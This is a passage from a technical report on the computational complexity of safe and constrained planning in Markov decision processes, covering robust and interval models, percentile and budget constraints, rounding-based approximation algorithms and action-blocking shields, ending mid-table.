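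*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is NP-hard to find one policy with the lowest worst-case regret. The reduction turns each clause of a 3SAT formula into a model. The agent goes through the variables in order and chooses true or false for each. In each clause's model, the run ends with a reward of 1 as soon as a choice satisfies the clause, and with no reward if none does. Any single clause can be satisfied, so the best value in each model is 1. A policy has zero regret in all models if and only if its choices satisfy the whole formula.

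The printed proof needs a small repair because the definition of value discounts later rewards. A policy that satisfies a clause at the fifth variable would therefore have some regret if another policy could satisfy it at the first. Increasing later rewards to exactly cancel the discount fixes this.

The reduction uses one model per clause, so it needs more models than Li's construction. But it needs no large numbers, so rounding doesn't make the problem easier. Lutz and colleagues consider only deterministic, memoryless policies, but the same construction shows that the problem is also hard for policies that use memory or randomness. Memory doesn't help, because the agent learns from a run that hasn't ended only that its earlier choices did not satisfy the clause. Randomising doesn't help either, because a random policy has zero regret only if every set of choices it might make satisfies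 the formula.

Lutz and colleagues also developed an exact search method and tested it on 13 problems with a limit of five minutes each. It found a provably optimal policy for nine of them, including a maintenance problem with 501 states and 18 models that it solved in nine seconds. On a grid with only 64 states and five models, the method ran out of time with a gap of 20 per cent between its best policy and its proven lower bound.

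Sometimes the operator learns the true model shortly before the run starts but has no time to prepare and approve a new policy. Lutz and colleagues suggest preparing a few policies in advance and choosing among them. In their tests, going from one policy to two reduced regret the most, and in two of the problems it eliminated regret entirely.

### When checking a policy is hard

Instead of listing models, an ambiguity set can contain every model that satisfies certain constraints. There may be infinitely many, so a planner can't evaluate a policy in each one. Grand-Clément (2026) shows in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that evaluating a given policy over such a set can be NP-hard. The proof uses Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit every node exactly once. Deciding whether a network has one is NP-hard.

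The construction has one state for each of the $n$ nodes and only one action, so the agent has no choices to make. It starts at a home node and earns a reward of 1 each time it is there. The ambiguity set contains all transition probabilities that use only the network's links and for which the probabilities of entering each node, summed over all the nodes the agent could come from, equal 1. Because of this last condition, the transition probabilities in one state restrict those in others.

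The condition also implies that, in the long run, the agent visits all the nodes it can reach equally often. On average, it therefore returns home after as many steps as there are nodes within reach, which is at most $n$. The worst model makes the agent return as late as possible. If it returns after exactly $n$ steps every time, its total discounted reward is

$$1+\gamma^n+\gamma^{2n}+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma^n}.$$

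No model in the set gives a reward below $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, which is about 2.91 with four nodes and $\gamma=0.9$. If the return time varies around an average of $n$ steps, the early returns add more discounted reward than the late ones take away. The worst-case reward therefore equals this bound if and only if, under some model, the agent always returns home after exactly $n$ steps. Such a model exists if and only if the network has a Hamiltonian cycle, so a fast way to compute the worst-case reward would also be a fast way to decide whether a network has such a cycle.

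### Rectangular ambiguity sets

In Li's constructions, the first transition reveals which way is wrong at every later decision. In the Hamiltonian construction, the probabilities at one node restrict those at the others. The standard remedy is to remove such dependence between states. An ambiguity set is *rectangular per state* if any transition probabilities allowed in one state can occur together with any allowed in another. The name comes from the rectangle, in which the range of $y$ is the same for every $x$.

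If the set is rectangular, we can find the worst case one state at a time. Let $\mathcal{P}_s$ be the set of transition probabilities allowed in state $s$. The best worst-case value satisfies the *robust Bellman equation*:

$$v(s)=\max_{\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_s}\;\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big(r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big).$$

We can think of this as a game in which the agent chooses its action probabilities in state $s$ and an opponent then chooses the worst transition probabilities for that state. If the set isn't rectangular, the opponent's choice in one state limits its choices in other states, and the equation no longer describes the original problem.

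A planner can solve the equation by value iteration, starting from any values. Each round multiplies the maximum error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma=0.9$ the error falls below 1 per cent of its starting value after 44 rounds. Within a round, each state needs only a small calculation, which is a linear program if linear inequalities define $\mathcal{P}_s$. For a fixed discount factor, the planner can therefore approximate the best value to within any chosen error in polynomial time.

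The best policy may require a probability that cannot be written as a fraction. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states, two actions and whole-number rewards in which the best policy takes one action with probability $\sqrt{3}-1$, or about 0.73.

A set that is rectangular *per state and action* gives the opponent even more freedom, because it can choose the transition probabilities for each action separately. The equation becomes simpler:

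$$v(s)=\max_a\Big(r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big).$$

The planner can now find the worst case for each action and pick the action whose worst case is best, so a deterministic policy is enough. If independence holds only per state, the agent may need to randomise so that the opponent can't choose the model that is worst for a single action.

Li's constructions show how much these assumptions can raise the worst-case cost. If the worst case can vary by state, "left" may be wrong at one decision and "right" at the next. A deterministic agent then goes the wrong way every time, but one that tosses a coin does so only half the time. If the worst case can also vary by action, both directions can be wrong at the same decision. In the first construction, every policy then has a worst-case cost of 6, so the planner has no reason to prefer one policy over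 another. The table below gives the lowest worst-case costs for memoryless policies with weights 1, 2 and 3.

| Construction and type of policy | The two listed models | Independence per state | Independence per state and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, deterministic | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| First, randomised | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Second, deterministic | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Second, randomised | 3 | 3.75 | 9 |

Since the larger set contains the original models, a policy that meets a cost limit for every model in the larger set also meets it for the original ones. Replacing a list with a rectangular set is therefore a conservative relaxation. If the limit is 3, however, a planner that assumes independence between state-action pairs wrongly reports that no safe policy exists.

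### Interval models

A common example of independence per state and action is the *interval MDP*, in which each transition probability lies between a lower and an upper bound. The only other condition is that the probabilities for each action add up to 1. Designers can derive such bounds by counting how often each outcome occurs in tests, and they also use them to build shields, components that block unsafe actions.

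The worst case for an action is easy to find. The planner sorts the possible next states by value and gives each one its lower bound. It then hands out the remaining probability, starting with the worst state and filling each one up to its upper bound before moving on to the next. Suppose a rover's climb can end in one of three places:

| Next state | Value | Probability range | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
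| Crater | 0 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Ledge | 0.5 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Summit | 1 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.60 |

The lower bounds add up to 0.75, and the worst case puts 0.10 of the remaining 0.25 on the crater and 0.15 on the ledge. The worst-case value of the climb is therefore $0.25\times 0.5+0.60\times 1=0.725$. If the value of a state is its best worst-case probability of staying safe, repeating this calculation over all states and actions gives the best guarantee the rover can achieve.

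### What the agent can no longer learn

Rectangularity also prevents the planner from using evidence about one state to plan for another. If a rover slips on loose sand on one slope, its planner can infer nothing about the next slope, because a rectangular set allows loose sand on one and firm sand on the other. Moldovan and Abbeel avoided this problem by keeping a correlated belief.

In Li's first construction with weights 1, 2 and 3, an agent with memory never incurs a cost above 1. If the model can vary independently at each state, the agent learns nothing about the other decisions from the first one, and the lowest worst-case cost is 3, even with memory.

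Memory can improve the worst-case value even if only one state is uncertain. Grand-Clément uses an example in which an agent returns to the same state every two steps and chooses between two actions. In one model, the first action always leads to a reward of 1 and the second to nothing. In the other model, the rewards are swapped. With $\gamma=0.9$, the best memoryless policy tosses a coin each time and has a worst-case value of 2.37. An agent with memory can toss a coin once, see which action works and keep using it, which raises the worst-case value to 4.29.

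If the ambiguity set also contains every mixture of the two models, memory no longer helps. In the worst mixture, each action leads to the reward half the time, so there is nothing useful to learn. More generally, Grand-Clément proves that some memoryless policy is optimal if the set is rectangular per state, includes all mixtures of its members and contains its own limits.

A planner with a list of models can recover some of the value of learning by replanning after each observation, as Moldovan and Abbeel's agent does. It can build a rectangular set from the list, act, remove the models that the observation rules out, and build a smaller set from the rest. In Li's first construction, only one model remains after the first decision, and the agent avoids all further costs. But if the planner assumes independence per state and action, it still computes a worst-case cost of 6 for the first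 plan. With a limit of 3, it would refuse to start, although the agent would never incur a cost of more than 1.

### Percentile guarantees

With a belief, the designer can ignore the least likely models instead of guarding against all of them. Erick Delage and Shie Mannor proposed such *percentile criteria* in 2010. The planner looks for the highest value $y$ that some policy achieves in all but a small share $\varepsilon$ of the models, weighted by their probability under the belief $\beta$:

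$$\text{maximise } y\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Pr{}_{P\sim\beta}\big[V_P^\pi(s_0)\ge y\big]\ge 1-\varepsilon .$$

The percentile criterion differs from the average over models in the definition of a δ-safe policy. Suppose a return policy always gets the agent home in 90 per cent of the models and never does in the rest. Its average probability of success is 0.9. Its value under the percentile criterion is 1 at $\varepsilon=0.1$, which excludes the worst 10 per cent of models, but 0 at $\varepsilon=0.05$, which excludes only half of the models where the policy fails.

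Delage and Mannor showed that the problem is tractable if the transition probabilities are known and the uncertain rewards follow a Gaussian distribution. The same reasoning works for uncertain costs. The expected cost of a policy is a weighted sum of the individual costs, with the occupancy measure $q$ as weights, so it is Gaussian too. If the costs have mean $\bar c$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the policy stays within a limit $d$ with 95 per cent confidence if

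$$q^{\top}\bar c+1.645\sqrt{q^{\top}\Sigma\,q}\;\le\;d .$$

For example, suppose one route has an estimated cost of 8 with a standard deviation of 4, and another has an estimated cost of 10 with a standard deviation of 1. The left side is 14.6 for the first route and 11.6 for the second, so with a limit of 12 only the second is acceptable. The values of $q$ that satisfy the inequality form a convex set, so the point halfway between any two of them also satisfies it. A planner can add the inequality to the program for a constrained MDP and still find the best policy to any chosen accuracy in polynomial time.

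If the transition probabilities are uncertain, $q$ differs from model to model, and this method no longer works. Li's result implies that the problem is then NP-hard, at least for memoryless policies. If there are two equally likely models and the designer requires more than 50 per cent confidence, the policy has to do well in both, which is the problem Li proved hard. For uncertain transition probabilities, Delage and Mannor therefore used an approximation that becomes more accurate as the agent collects more data.

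A rectangular set can also give a percentile guarantee. Grand-Clément notes that if a set estimated from data contains the true model with probability 95 per cent, then a policy achieves at least its worst-case value over that set with at least the same probability. The guarantee is often too cautious, because the set has to contain the true probabilities for every transition at once. Suppose there are 200 combinations of state and action, each with two possible outcomes and 1,000 observations. A standard bound puts a single probability within 0.043 of its observed frequency with 95 per cent confidence. To have 95 per cent confidence in all 200 together, the planner has to widen each interval to 0.067 on either side, even for transitions that hardly affect the chosen policy.

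## Deterministic policies and budgets that no run may exceed

Planning can be NP-hard even for an agent that knows every transition probability, if the agent must follow a deterministic policy or if no single run may exceed the budget. The linear program for a constrained MDP enforces neither requirement, because its best solution may be a random mixture of policies and its budget applies to the average over runs.

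### The ban on randomising

Designers may want to ban randomising because deterministic policies are more predictable and easier to implement. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. But deterministic policies correspond only to separate points of the polytope of occupancy measures, and finding the right point can be as hard as finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip that visits every node of a network exactly once.

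Eugene Feinberg proved this in 2000, and *Hamiltonian Cycles and Subsets of Discounted Occupational Measures* (Eshragh, Filar and colleagues, 2018) restates his construction. Each of the network's $n$ nodes is a state, and each link is an action that always takes the agent along that link. The agent starts at a home node, and its expected discounted number of visits there must be exactly $1/(1-\gamma^n)$. A deterministic, memoryless agent always leaves a node by the same link, so if it revisits another node before it gets home, it loops forever without getting home. It therefore either never comes home or comes home every $k$ steps, for some $k$ no larger than $n$. If it comes home every $k$ steps, it makes $1/(1-\gamma^k)$ discounted visits, which equals the required number only if $k=n$, and its route is then a Hamiltonian cycle. Deciding whether a suitable deterministic policy exists is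 therefore NP-hard.

An agent that randomises can make the required number of visits without a Hamiltonian cycle. With five nodes and $\gamma=0.9$, that number is about 2.44 discounted visits. Suppose the network has a three-step loop through home, and a side road from home to two nodes that the agent can alternate between forever. An agent that takes the loop with probability 0.81 and the side road otherwise also makes about 2.44 visits, because $0.81\times 0.9^3=0.9^5$. According to a result that Eshragh and colleagues cite, every corner of this polytope is either a Hamiltonian cycle or a policy that randomises in exactly one state. Linear programming finds a corner quickly, but that corner may be a randomised policy.

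Requiring an exact number of visits sets both an upper and a lower limit. A small variation, not in the paper, shows that a single limit is enough to make the problem hard. Let each visit home earn a reward of 1 and cost 1, and set the cost limit at $1/(1-\gamma^n)$. A deterministic, memoryless agent that comes home in fewer than $n$ steps exceeds the limit, and one that never comes home earns only 1, for starting there. The best reward is therefore $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ if the network has a Hamiltonian cycle and at most 1 if it does not. With 20 nodes and $\gamma=1-1/n^2$, these rewards are about 20.5 and 1. So for deterministic, memoryless policies, even getting within a factor of two of the best reward is NP-hard.

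These constructions depend on the agent having no memory. An agent that counts its steps can often use up the extra time by going back and forth along one road, and a planner can quickly check whether some walk first returns home after exactly $n$ steps.

Savas, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints*, prove a similar result for an agent that must reach a destination with the highest possible probability while keeping its discounted cost low. They reduce from the Hamiltonian path problem with given start and end nodes. Only the last step, into the destination, has a cost, and discounting reduces that cost more the later the step comes. A deterministic, memoryless agent cannot visit a node twice and still arrive, so it arrives latest if it visits every node exactly once. The cost limit can therefore be set so that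 only a Hamiltonian path meets it. The problem is also in NP, because the policies are memoryless.

If the agent can randomise, there may be no best policy, because it can always lower its expected cost by delaying a costly move a little longer. In an example from Savas and colleagues, the agent can wait at no cost or move to the destination at a cost of 1. If it moves with probability $p$ at each step, it is certain to arrive eventually, and its expected discounted cost is $p/(1-\gamma(1-p))$. With $\gamma=0.9$, this is 0.092 for $p=0.01$ and 0.0099 for $p=0.001$. At $p=0$ the cost is zero, but the agent never arrives. Savas and colleagues show how to compute, in polynomial time, a randomised policy whose cost is as close to the infimum as the designer wants.

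For deterministic policies, they extend the linear program with a variable $\Delta(s,a)$ for each state and action that must be either 0 or 1:

$$q(s,a)\le M\,\Delta(s,a),\qquad \sum_a\Delta(s,a)\le 1.$$

If $M$ is large enough, these conditions let at most one action in each state have a positive occupancy measure $q(s,a)$, without limiting the size of that action's measure. For discounted occupancy measures, $M=1/(1-\gamma)$ suffices. The result is a *mixed-integer linear program*, which standard solvers can solve exactly when it is small, but which becomes intractable when it is large. Savas and colleagues also offer a faster approximation, which discounts each cost as if the agent incurred it at the earliest possible moment. This overestimates the cost of late steps, but linear programming can then find a deterministic policy that is optimal for the modified costs.

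### Three offers and a budget of 6

Suppose an agent has a budget of 6 and knows in advance the three offers it will receive. It must accept or decline each one before the next arrives.

| Offer | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 4 |
| Second | 6 | 3 |
| Third | 5 | 3 |

If no run may cost more than 6, the agent should decline the first offer and accept the other two, which earns 11. Accepting the first offer would leave 2, too little for either of the others, so the agent would earn 10.

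Under a limit of 6 on the expected cost, the agent should always accept the first offer and accept the second with probability 2/3. It then earns $10+\tfrac23\times 6=14$ on average, at an average cost of $4+\tfrac23\times 3=6$, but each run has a 2/3 chance of costing 7.

Lowering the expected-cost limit does not solve this. With a limit of 4, the agent always accepts only the first offer, so it earns 10 and no run costs more than 6. With any limit between 4 and 7, it also accepts the second offer on some runs, and those runs cost 7. No expected-cost limit produces the policy that earns 11. The loss is small here, but McMahan and Zhu (2024) show in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that it can be arbitrarily large.

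They study budgets that must hold at every moment of every run:

$$\Pr{}_\pi\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{t}c(S_i,A_i)\le d\ \text{ for every } t\Big]=1.$$

If costs are never negative, the running total is highest at the end, so limiting it at every step is the same as limiting the undiscounted total for the whole run. The two limits differ if the agent can refuel, which counts as a negative cost. Suppose a car has 6 litres in its tank and needs 8 to reach a filling station, where it would take on 5. The total cost is 8 − 5 = 3 litres, which is within the budget of 6, but the car runs out of fuel before it reaches the station.

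Choosing among offers is the *Knapsack problem*, the standard NP-hard problem of deciding whether some selection from a list of items has at least a given total value without exceeding a given total weight. McMahan and Zhu turn each item into an offer whose reward is the item's value and whose cost is its weight. The MDP has one state, two actions (accept and decline) and one step per item. The agent can earn at least the given value within the budget if and only if such a selection exists, so finding the best policy is NP-hard even though nothing in the environment is random.

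Randomising does not help when no run may exceed the budget. Every run that an allowed randomised policy can produce stays within the budget, so the agent can replace each random choice with the best of the actions it might have taken. The resulting deterministic policy also stays within the budget, and its expected reward is at least as high.

The same reduction applies to deterministic policies under an expected-cost limit. Since the environment is not random, a deterministic policy produces the same run every time, and its expected cost is the cost of that run. The best reward a deterministic policy can get from the three offers is therefore 11 under either kind of limit. Memory makes no difference here because the agent has nothing to learn from the run.

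### Adding the accumulated cost to the state

When costs are random, the agent needs to remember what it has spent. In an example from McMahan and Zhu, the first step costs either nothing or the whole budget $d$, with equal probability. The agent then receives an offer with a cost of $d$ and a reward of, say, 10. An agent that remembers the first cost accepts the offer if that cost was zero, and earns 5 on average. A memoryless agent has to decline every time and earns nothing. Under an expected-cost limit of $d$, a memoryless agent could accept half the time and also earn 5 on average, but a quarter of its runs would cost $2d$.

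The agent does not need to remember every past cost, because their total is enough. McMahan and Zhu therefore build a larger MDP whose states are pairs of an original state and an accumulated cost:

1. Start with the initial state and a cost of 0.
2. In each pair, allow only the actions that are certain to keep the total within the budget at the next step.
3. Add every pair that these actions can lead to, and repeat until the last step.
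4. Solve the larger MDP by working backwards from the end, as if there were no budget.

An action that fits the budget now may still lead to a pair with no allowed actions. The planner gives such a pair a value of minus infinity, so the best policy avoids it whenever a feasible policy exists.

For the three offers, the larger MDP has six decision points:

| Next offer | Cost so far | Best choice | Further reward |
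|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 0 | accept | 5 |
| Third | 3 | accept | 5 |
| Third | 4 | decline | 0 |
| Second | 0 | accept | 11 |
| Second | 4 | decline | 0 |
| First | 0 | decline | 11 |

The running time is proportional to the largest number of different cost totals that can occur at any one step, which McMahan and Zhu call the *cost diversity*. As with the weights in Partition, small whole-number costs produce few different totals. But if the costs are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every selection of offers has a different total, so 30 offers can produce about a billion totals.

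In general, each extra binary digit in the costs can double the number of totals. The method therefore runs in polynomial time if the number of digits grows no faster than the logarithm of the size of the MDP. McMahan and Zhu tested it on random Knapsack problems with costs between 0 and 1. With just 15 steps, it took about a minute.

### Rounding the costs

Rounding the costs reduces the number of possible totals. McMahan and Zhu round each cost down to a multiple of some unit, so a policy's rounded cost never exceeds its true cost. Every policy that meets the true budget therefore also meets the rounded one, and the planner finds a policy that earns at least as much as the best of these. However, the actual cost of the policy it finds may exceed the true budget.

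With a unit of 2, for example, the costs of the three offers become 4, 2 and 2. The first two offers then appear to cost 6 in total, so the planner accepts them and earns 16 at an actual cost of 7. Over $H$ steps, the excess is at most $H$ times the unit, so a unit of $\varepsilon/H$ keeps it within $\varepsilon$. A designer who cannot accept any excess can first subtract $\varepsilon$ from the budget. The policy then never exceeds the original budget, but its reward is only guaranteed to be at least the best possible under the smaller budget. Even a tiny reduction from 6 lowers the best reward for the three offers from 11 to 10, and in other problems the drop can be far larger.

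McMahan and Zhu's method runs in polynomial time if no single cost is too large compared with the budget. This condition always holds when costs are never negative, because the agent can't take an action that costs more than the whole budget. With negative costs, the problem can remain NP-hard even when the agent is allowed to exceed the budget by a small amount.

On random Knapsack problems with 100 steps, the method took about two seconds when it was allowed to exceed the budget by 10 per cent. In a separate test with up to 50 steps, McMahan and Zhu compared the rewards with and without the reduced budget. The optimum always lies between these two rewards, which were close even in the worst of ten trials. This suggests that rounding loses little reward on typical problems of this kind, but randomly generated Knapsack problems are not necessarily hard.

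### Rounding the rewards

McMahan's 2024 algorithm finds a policy that never exceeds the budget, but it only approximates the optimal reward. It is an FPTAS (fully polynomial-time approximation scheme), so it comes within any chosen error of that reward in time polynomial in the input size and in one over the error.

The algorithm looks for the lowest cost at which the agent can earn a given reward. For the three offers, the answers are as follows:

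| Required reward | Lowest cost |
|---|---|
| up to 6 | 3 |
| more than 6, up to 10 | 4 |
| more than 10, up to 11 | 6 |
| more than 11, up to 16 | 7 |
| more than 16, up to 21 | 10 |

The highest reward the agent can get within a budget of 6 is 11. Extending the algorithm to random environments requires three more ideas.

The first is to add a *value demand* to the state. In state $s$ with demand $v$, the agent must still earn at least $v$ on average. It chooses an action and a new demand $v_{s'}$ for each possible next state. For a budget on the total cost of every run, the lowest cost satisfies

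$$C_t(s,v)=\min_{a,\,(v_{s'})}\Big(c(s,a)+\max_{s'}C_{t+1}(s',v_{s'})\Big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v_{s'}\ge v.$$

The maximum covers only the next states that can occur. After the last step, the cost is 0 if the remaining demand is at most 0, and infinite otherwise. Suppose an agent must still earn 8, and its action earns nothing now but leads to one of two states with equal probability. It can demand 8 in both states, or 16 in one and nothing in the other. The algorithm picks the demands that minimize the larger of the two states' costs.

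With 20 possible next states and 100 possible demands for each, there are $100^{20}$ ways to set the demands. Choosing among them is itself a kind of Knapsack problem, so McMahan uses dynamic programming within each step. The algorithm goes through the next states one at a time, adding up the average reward demanded so far. For each partial sum, it keeps only the lowest-cost way of meeting the rest of the demand.

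Finally, the algorithm rounds the demands and partial sums down to multiples of a small unit, so that they can take only a limited number of values. With $n$ states and $H$ steps, a unit of $\varepsilon/(H(n+1)+1)$ keeps the total loss of reward below $\varepsilon$. Rounding down makes the demands easier to meet, so it never rules out a policy that fits the budget. The algorithm does not round the costs, so the policy it finds stays within the budget.

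A simplified version for the three offers rounds the rewards down to multiples of 5, giving 10, 5 and 5. The cheapest way to earn a rounded reward of 10 is to accept the first offer, at a cost of 4. The agent earns 10 instead of 11, but it stays within budget, unlike when the planner rounded the costs.

For an absolute error of $\varepsilon$, with $k$ actions and rewards of size at most $R$, the running time is at most proportional to $H^7n^5kR^3/\varepsilon^3$. This is polynomial only if $R$ is not exponentially large. If rewards are non-negative, another version guarantees at least $1-\varepsilon$ times the best reward, and its running time depends on the rewards and transition probabilities only through the logarithms of the largest and smallest rewards and of the smallest transition probability. McMahan argues that some such assumptions about rewards are unavoidable. The bound is also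 far from practical, since $H^7n^5$ alone is $10^{12}$ with ten steps and ten states. However, it is a worst-case bound, and McMahan sketches a faster variant.

If the equation uses the average future cost instead of the maximum, the same algorithm finds deterministic policies under an expected-cost limit. This does not contradict the hardness of approximation in the Hamiltonian example, because McMahan's policies use memory. The agent has to remember its current value demand, so it may act differently on two visits to the same state.

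### Two budgets

With a single budget, a planner can quickly determine whether any policy meets it by ignoring the rewards and working backwards to find the lowest worst-case cost. McMahan's algorithm then only has to approximate the reward. McMahan and Zhu prove that with two budgets, such as fuel and time, finding any policy that meets both is NP-hard.

Their reduction from Partition resembles Li's first construction, with two budgets in place of two models. Each budget equals half the sum of the numbers, and at each step the agent must charge the next number to one budget or the other. It can stay within both if and only if the numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Tossing a coin at every step got around Li's construction but does not help here, because every run must stay within both budgets.

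An algorithm that always found a policy meeting both budgets whenever one existed could be used to solve Partition, no matter how little reward the policy earned. McMahan's FPTAS therefore can't extend to two budgets unless P equals NP. To get a fast method, the designer has to let the agent exceed the budgets slightly.

### A limit on the probability of overspending

A designer may accept a small chance that a run goes over budget. In *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, Haase and Kiefer (2014) study whether an agent can keep its total cost within a budget with at least a given probability.

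In their example, the budget is 5 and the first step costs 1 or 3 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a fixed cost of 3 and a gamble that costs 1 or 6 with equal probability.

| First cost | Fixed cost of 3 | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | total 4, always within budget | total 2 or 7, within budget half the time |
| 3 | total 6, always over budget | total 4 or 9, within budget half the time |

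The agent should choose the fixed cost if the first cost was 1 and gamble if it was 3, which keeps it within budget with probability 3/4. If it ignored the first cost, it would succeed half the time, whichever action it chose. A policy that minimises expected cost also succeeds half the time, because it always chooses the fixed cost of 3 over the gamble's average of 3.5.

This requirement can encourage reckless behaviour, because any run that exceeds the budget counts as a failure, no matter by how much. McMahan and Zhu note that an agent already over budget has no reason to limit further spending.

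Even checking a fixed policy can be hard. Suppose an agent accepts each of the three earlier offers with probability 1/2. Of the eight equally likely selections, five cost at most 6, so the agent stays within budget with probability 5/8. With 50 offers there are $2^{50}$ selections, and computing the exact probability means counting how many of them fit the budget. Haase and Kiefer prove that comparing such a probability with a threshold is PP-complete if no run can return to a state it has left. PP, a class of decision problems closely related to counting, contains NP, and most theorists expect it to be larger. Sampling runs gives a good estimate quickly, but it can't determine which side of the threshold the probability is on when the two are very close.

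If the agent also makes choices, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. Haase and Kiefer's proof uses a game in which a player and an opponent go through a list of numbers and take turns deciding whether to add the next one to a total. The player wins if the final total equals a target. Deciding whether the player can always win is PSPACE-complete. In the MDP, the agent is the player and coin tosses replace the opponent.

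A budget only sets an upper limit, so the agent also needs a reason to spend enough to reach the target. Haase and Kiefer therefore give each unit of spending a small chance of ending the run immediately. The run succeeds if the total is within the budget at that point. If the run reaches the end of the list, a final cost takes it over budget. The agent does best by spending as much as the budget allows, so it aims for the target.

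If runs can return to earlier states, they may be exponentially long. Haase and Kiefer show that the problem is then EXPTIME-complete for requirements that combine several inequalities, such as a total between 10 and 12. They leave open whether it is as hard for a single upper limit. In either case, a planner can record the accumulated cost in the state and use linear programming, which takes time polynomial in the budget but exponential in its number of digits.

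### Exceeding several limits slightly

*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) gives a method for handling several limits, possibly of different kinds. For example, a delivery robot might have a fuel budget for every run, a limit on expected wear, and a limit on the probability of arriving late. The agent carries budgets in its state instead of a value demand. At each step, it assigns a budget to every possible next state so that the current cost and the future budgets together stay within the present budget. As in the 2024 algorithm, the planner considers the next states one at a time and rounds the partial sums.

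The rounding methods make different compromises:

| Method | Limits it can handle | Reward | Budget or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| McMahan and Zhu, rounded costs | a fixed number of budgets for every run | at least the optimum | exceeded by up to $\varepsilon$ |
| McMahan, value demands | one budget for every run, or one expected-cost limit | up to $\varepsilon$ below the optimum | met exactly |
| McMahan, assigned budgets | a fixed number of limits, including limits on probability | at least the optimum | exceeded by up to $\varepsilon$ |

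"Optimum" here means the best reward of any policy that does not exceed any limit. The number of limits has to be fixed because it appears in the exponent of the running time.

If the designer allows total spending above the budget $d$ with probability at most $\alpha$, the 2025 method guarantees only that the total exceeds $d+\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\alpha+\varepsilon$. With $\alpha=0.01$, an error of $\varepsilon=0.01$ would double the permitted risk, so the designer needs a much smaller $\varepsilon$, which makes the computation longer. Alternatively, the designer can subtract $\varepsilon$ from both $d$ and $\alpha$ before planning. Any policy the method then finds meets the original limits, but if it finds none, a policy that meets them may still exist.

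## Shields: replacing the set of safe policies by permitted actions

The methods described so far all produce a policy. Often, though, the policy comes from elsewhere, such as a neural network that is still learning, and nobody can check it directly. A designer can then put a *shield* between the agent and the environment. The shield checks every action the agent proposes and replaces any that is not permitted with one that is. The shield needs a model of the environment, but it works with any policy.

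### Permitted actions when no risk is allowed

If the agent must never reach a bad state, the designer can compute the permitted actions in advance with the deletion procedure for a known model. At run time the shield only looks up the current state's permitted actions. If the agent proposes probabilities instead of a single action, the shield removes the forbidden actions and rescales the rest. For example, if a rover would go east with probability 0.6, north with probability 0.3 and towards a crater with probability 0.1, the shield changes these probabilities to 2/3, 1/3 and 0. If every proposed action is forbidden, the shield chooses at random among the permitted ones. Alternatively, the agent can receive the list of permitted actions before it chooses.

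This *classical shield* is exact, meaning that a policy is certain to avoid the bad states if and only if it never takes a deleted action. The shield therefore makes every policy safe and never changes one that is already safe. With 50 squares and four moves on each, a table of 200 yes-or-no entries describes every safe policy, even though there may be around $10^{30}$ of them, counting only those that use no randomness or memory.

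A table of permitted actions is enough because the agent can combine them freely. If two policies are certain to avoid the crater, so is a policy that follows one of them on some squares and the other on the rest. The same independence between states makes rectangular ambiguity sets easy to handle, though there it applies to the model instead of the agent's choices.

### Why this fails once some risk is allowed

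Moldovan and Abbeel give a counterexample to using lists of safe states and actions. In it, two policies start by taking action a in state S, but one is safe at a level of 0.8 and the other always ends in a dead end. A shield that blocks this action therefore blocks a safe policy, and if the shield permits it, safety depends on what the agent does later.

Blocking a later action would permit one of these two policies and rule out the other, but no fixed table can limit how often the agent takes an action. The risk limit allows five trips by the rover's earlier short cut but not six, and a table can only permit the short cut every time or never.

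A shield with memory could count the trips, but Heck and colleagues prove that even a shield that remembers the whole run can't both guarantee that the risk stays within a threshold and permit every safe policy. In their example, the threshold is 0.5, and a run leads to one of two sites with equal probability. At each site, the agent can choose a safe action or one that is certain to end in disaster.

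| Policy | Action at site 1 | Action at site 2 | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | safe | safe | 0 |
| B | fatal | safe | 0.5 |
| C | safe | fatal | 0.5 |
| D | fatal | fatal | 1 |

Suppose the agent is at site 1 and proposes the fatal action. If the shield blocks it, the shield interferes with policy B, which is safe. If the shield permits it, the shield has to block the fatal action at site 2, since otherwise it would permit policy D. But then it interferes with policy C, which is also safe.

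More memory doesn't help because each run visits only one site. Whether the fatal action at site 1 is acceptable depends on what the agent would have done at site 2, and the run contains no information about that. A planner that has the whole policy can add up the two risks.

The theorem covers every threshold strictly between 0 and 1. For a threshold of 0.1, for example, we can add a first step that ends the run in disaster with probability 0.05, leads to the two-site example with probability 0.1, and ends the run safely otherwise. The total risk is then at most 0.1 if and only if the risk within the example is at most 0.5.

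### Choosing the most permissive set of actions

A designer who accepts that a shield will block some safe policies may still want it to block as little as possible. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) studies tables that permit one or more actions in each state. A table is acceptable if every policy that uses only permitted actions meets the requirement. The designer chooses a penalty for each blocked action, and the aim is to minimize the total penalty. The total can be a plain sum over all states or account for how often the agent would reach each state.

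Dräger and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard by reduction from Knapsack. A simple version with a risk threshold, constructed for this report, shows the connection to Knapsack. A run leads to one of three sites with equal probability. Each site has a safe action and a risky one, and the total risk may be at most 0.06.

| Site | Risk of the risky action | Contribution to total risk | Penalty for blocking it |
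|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 5 |

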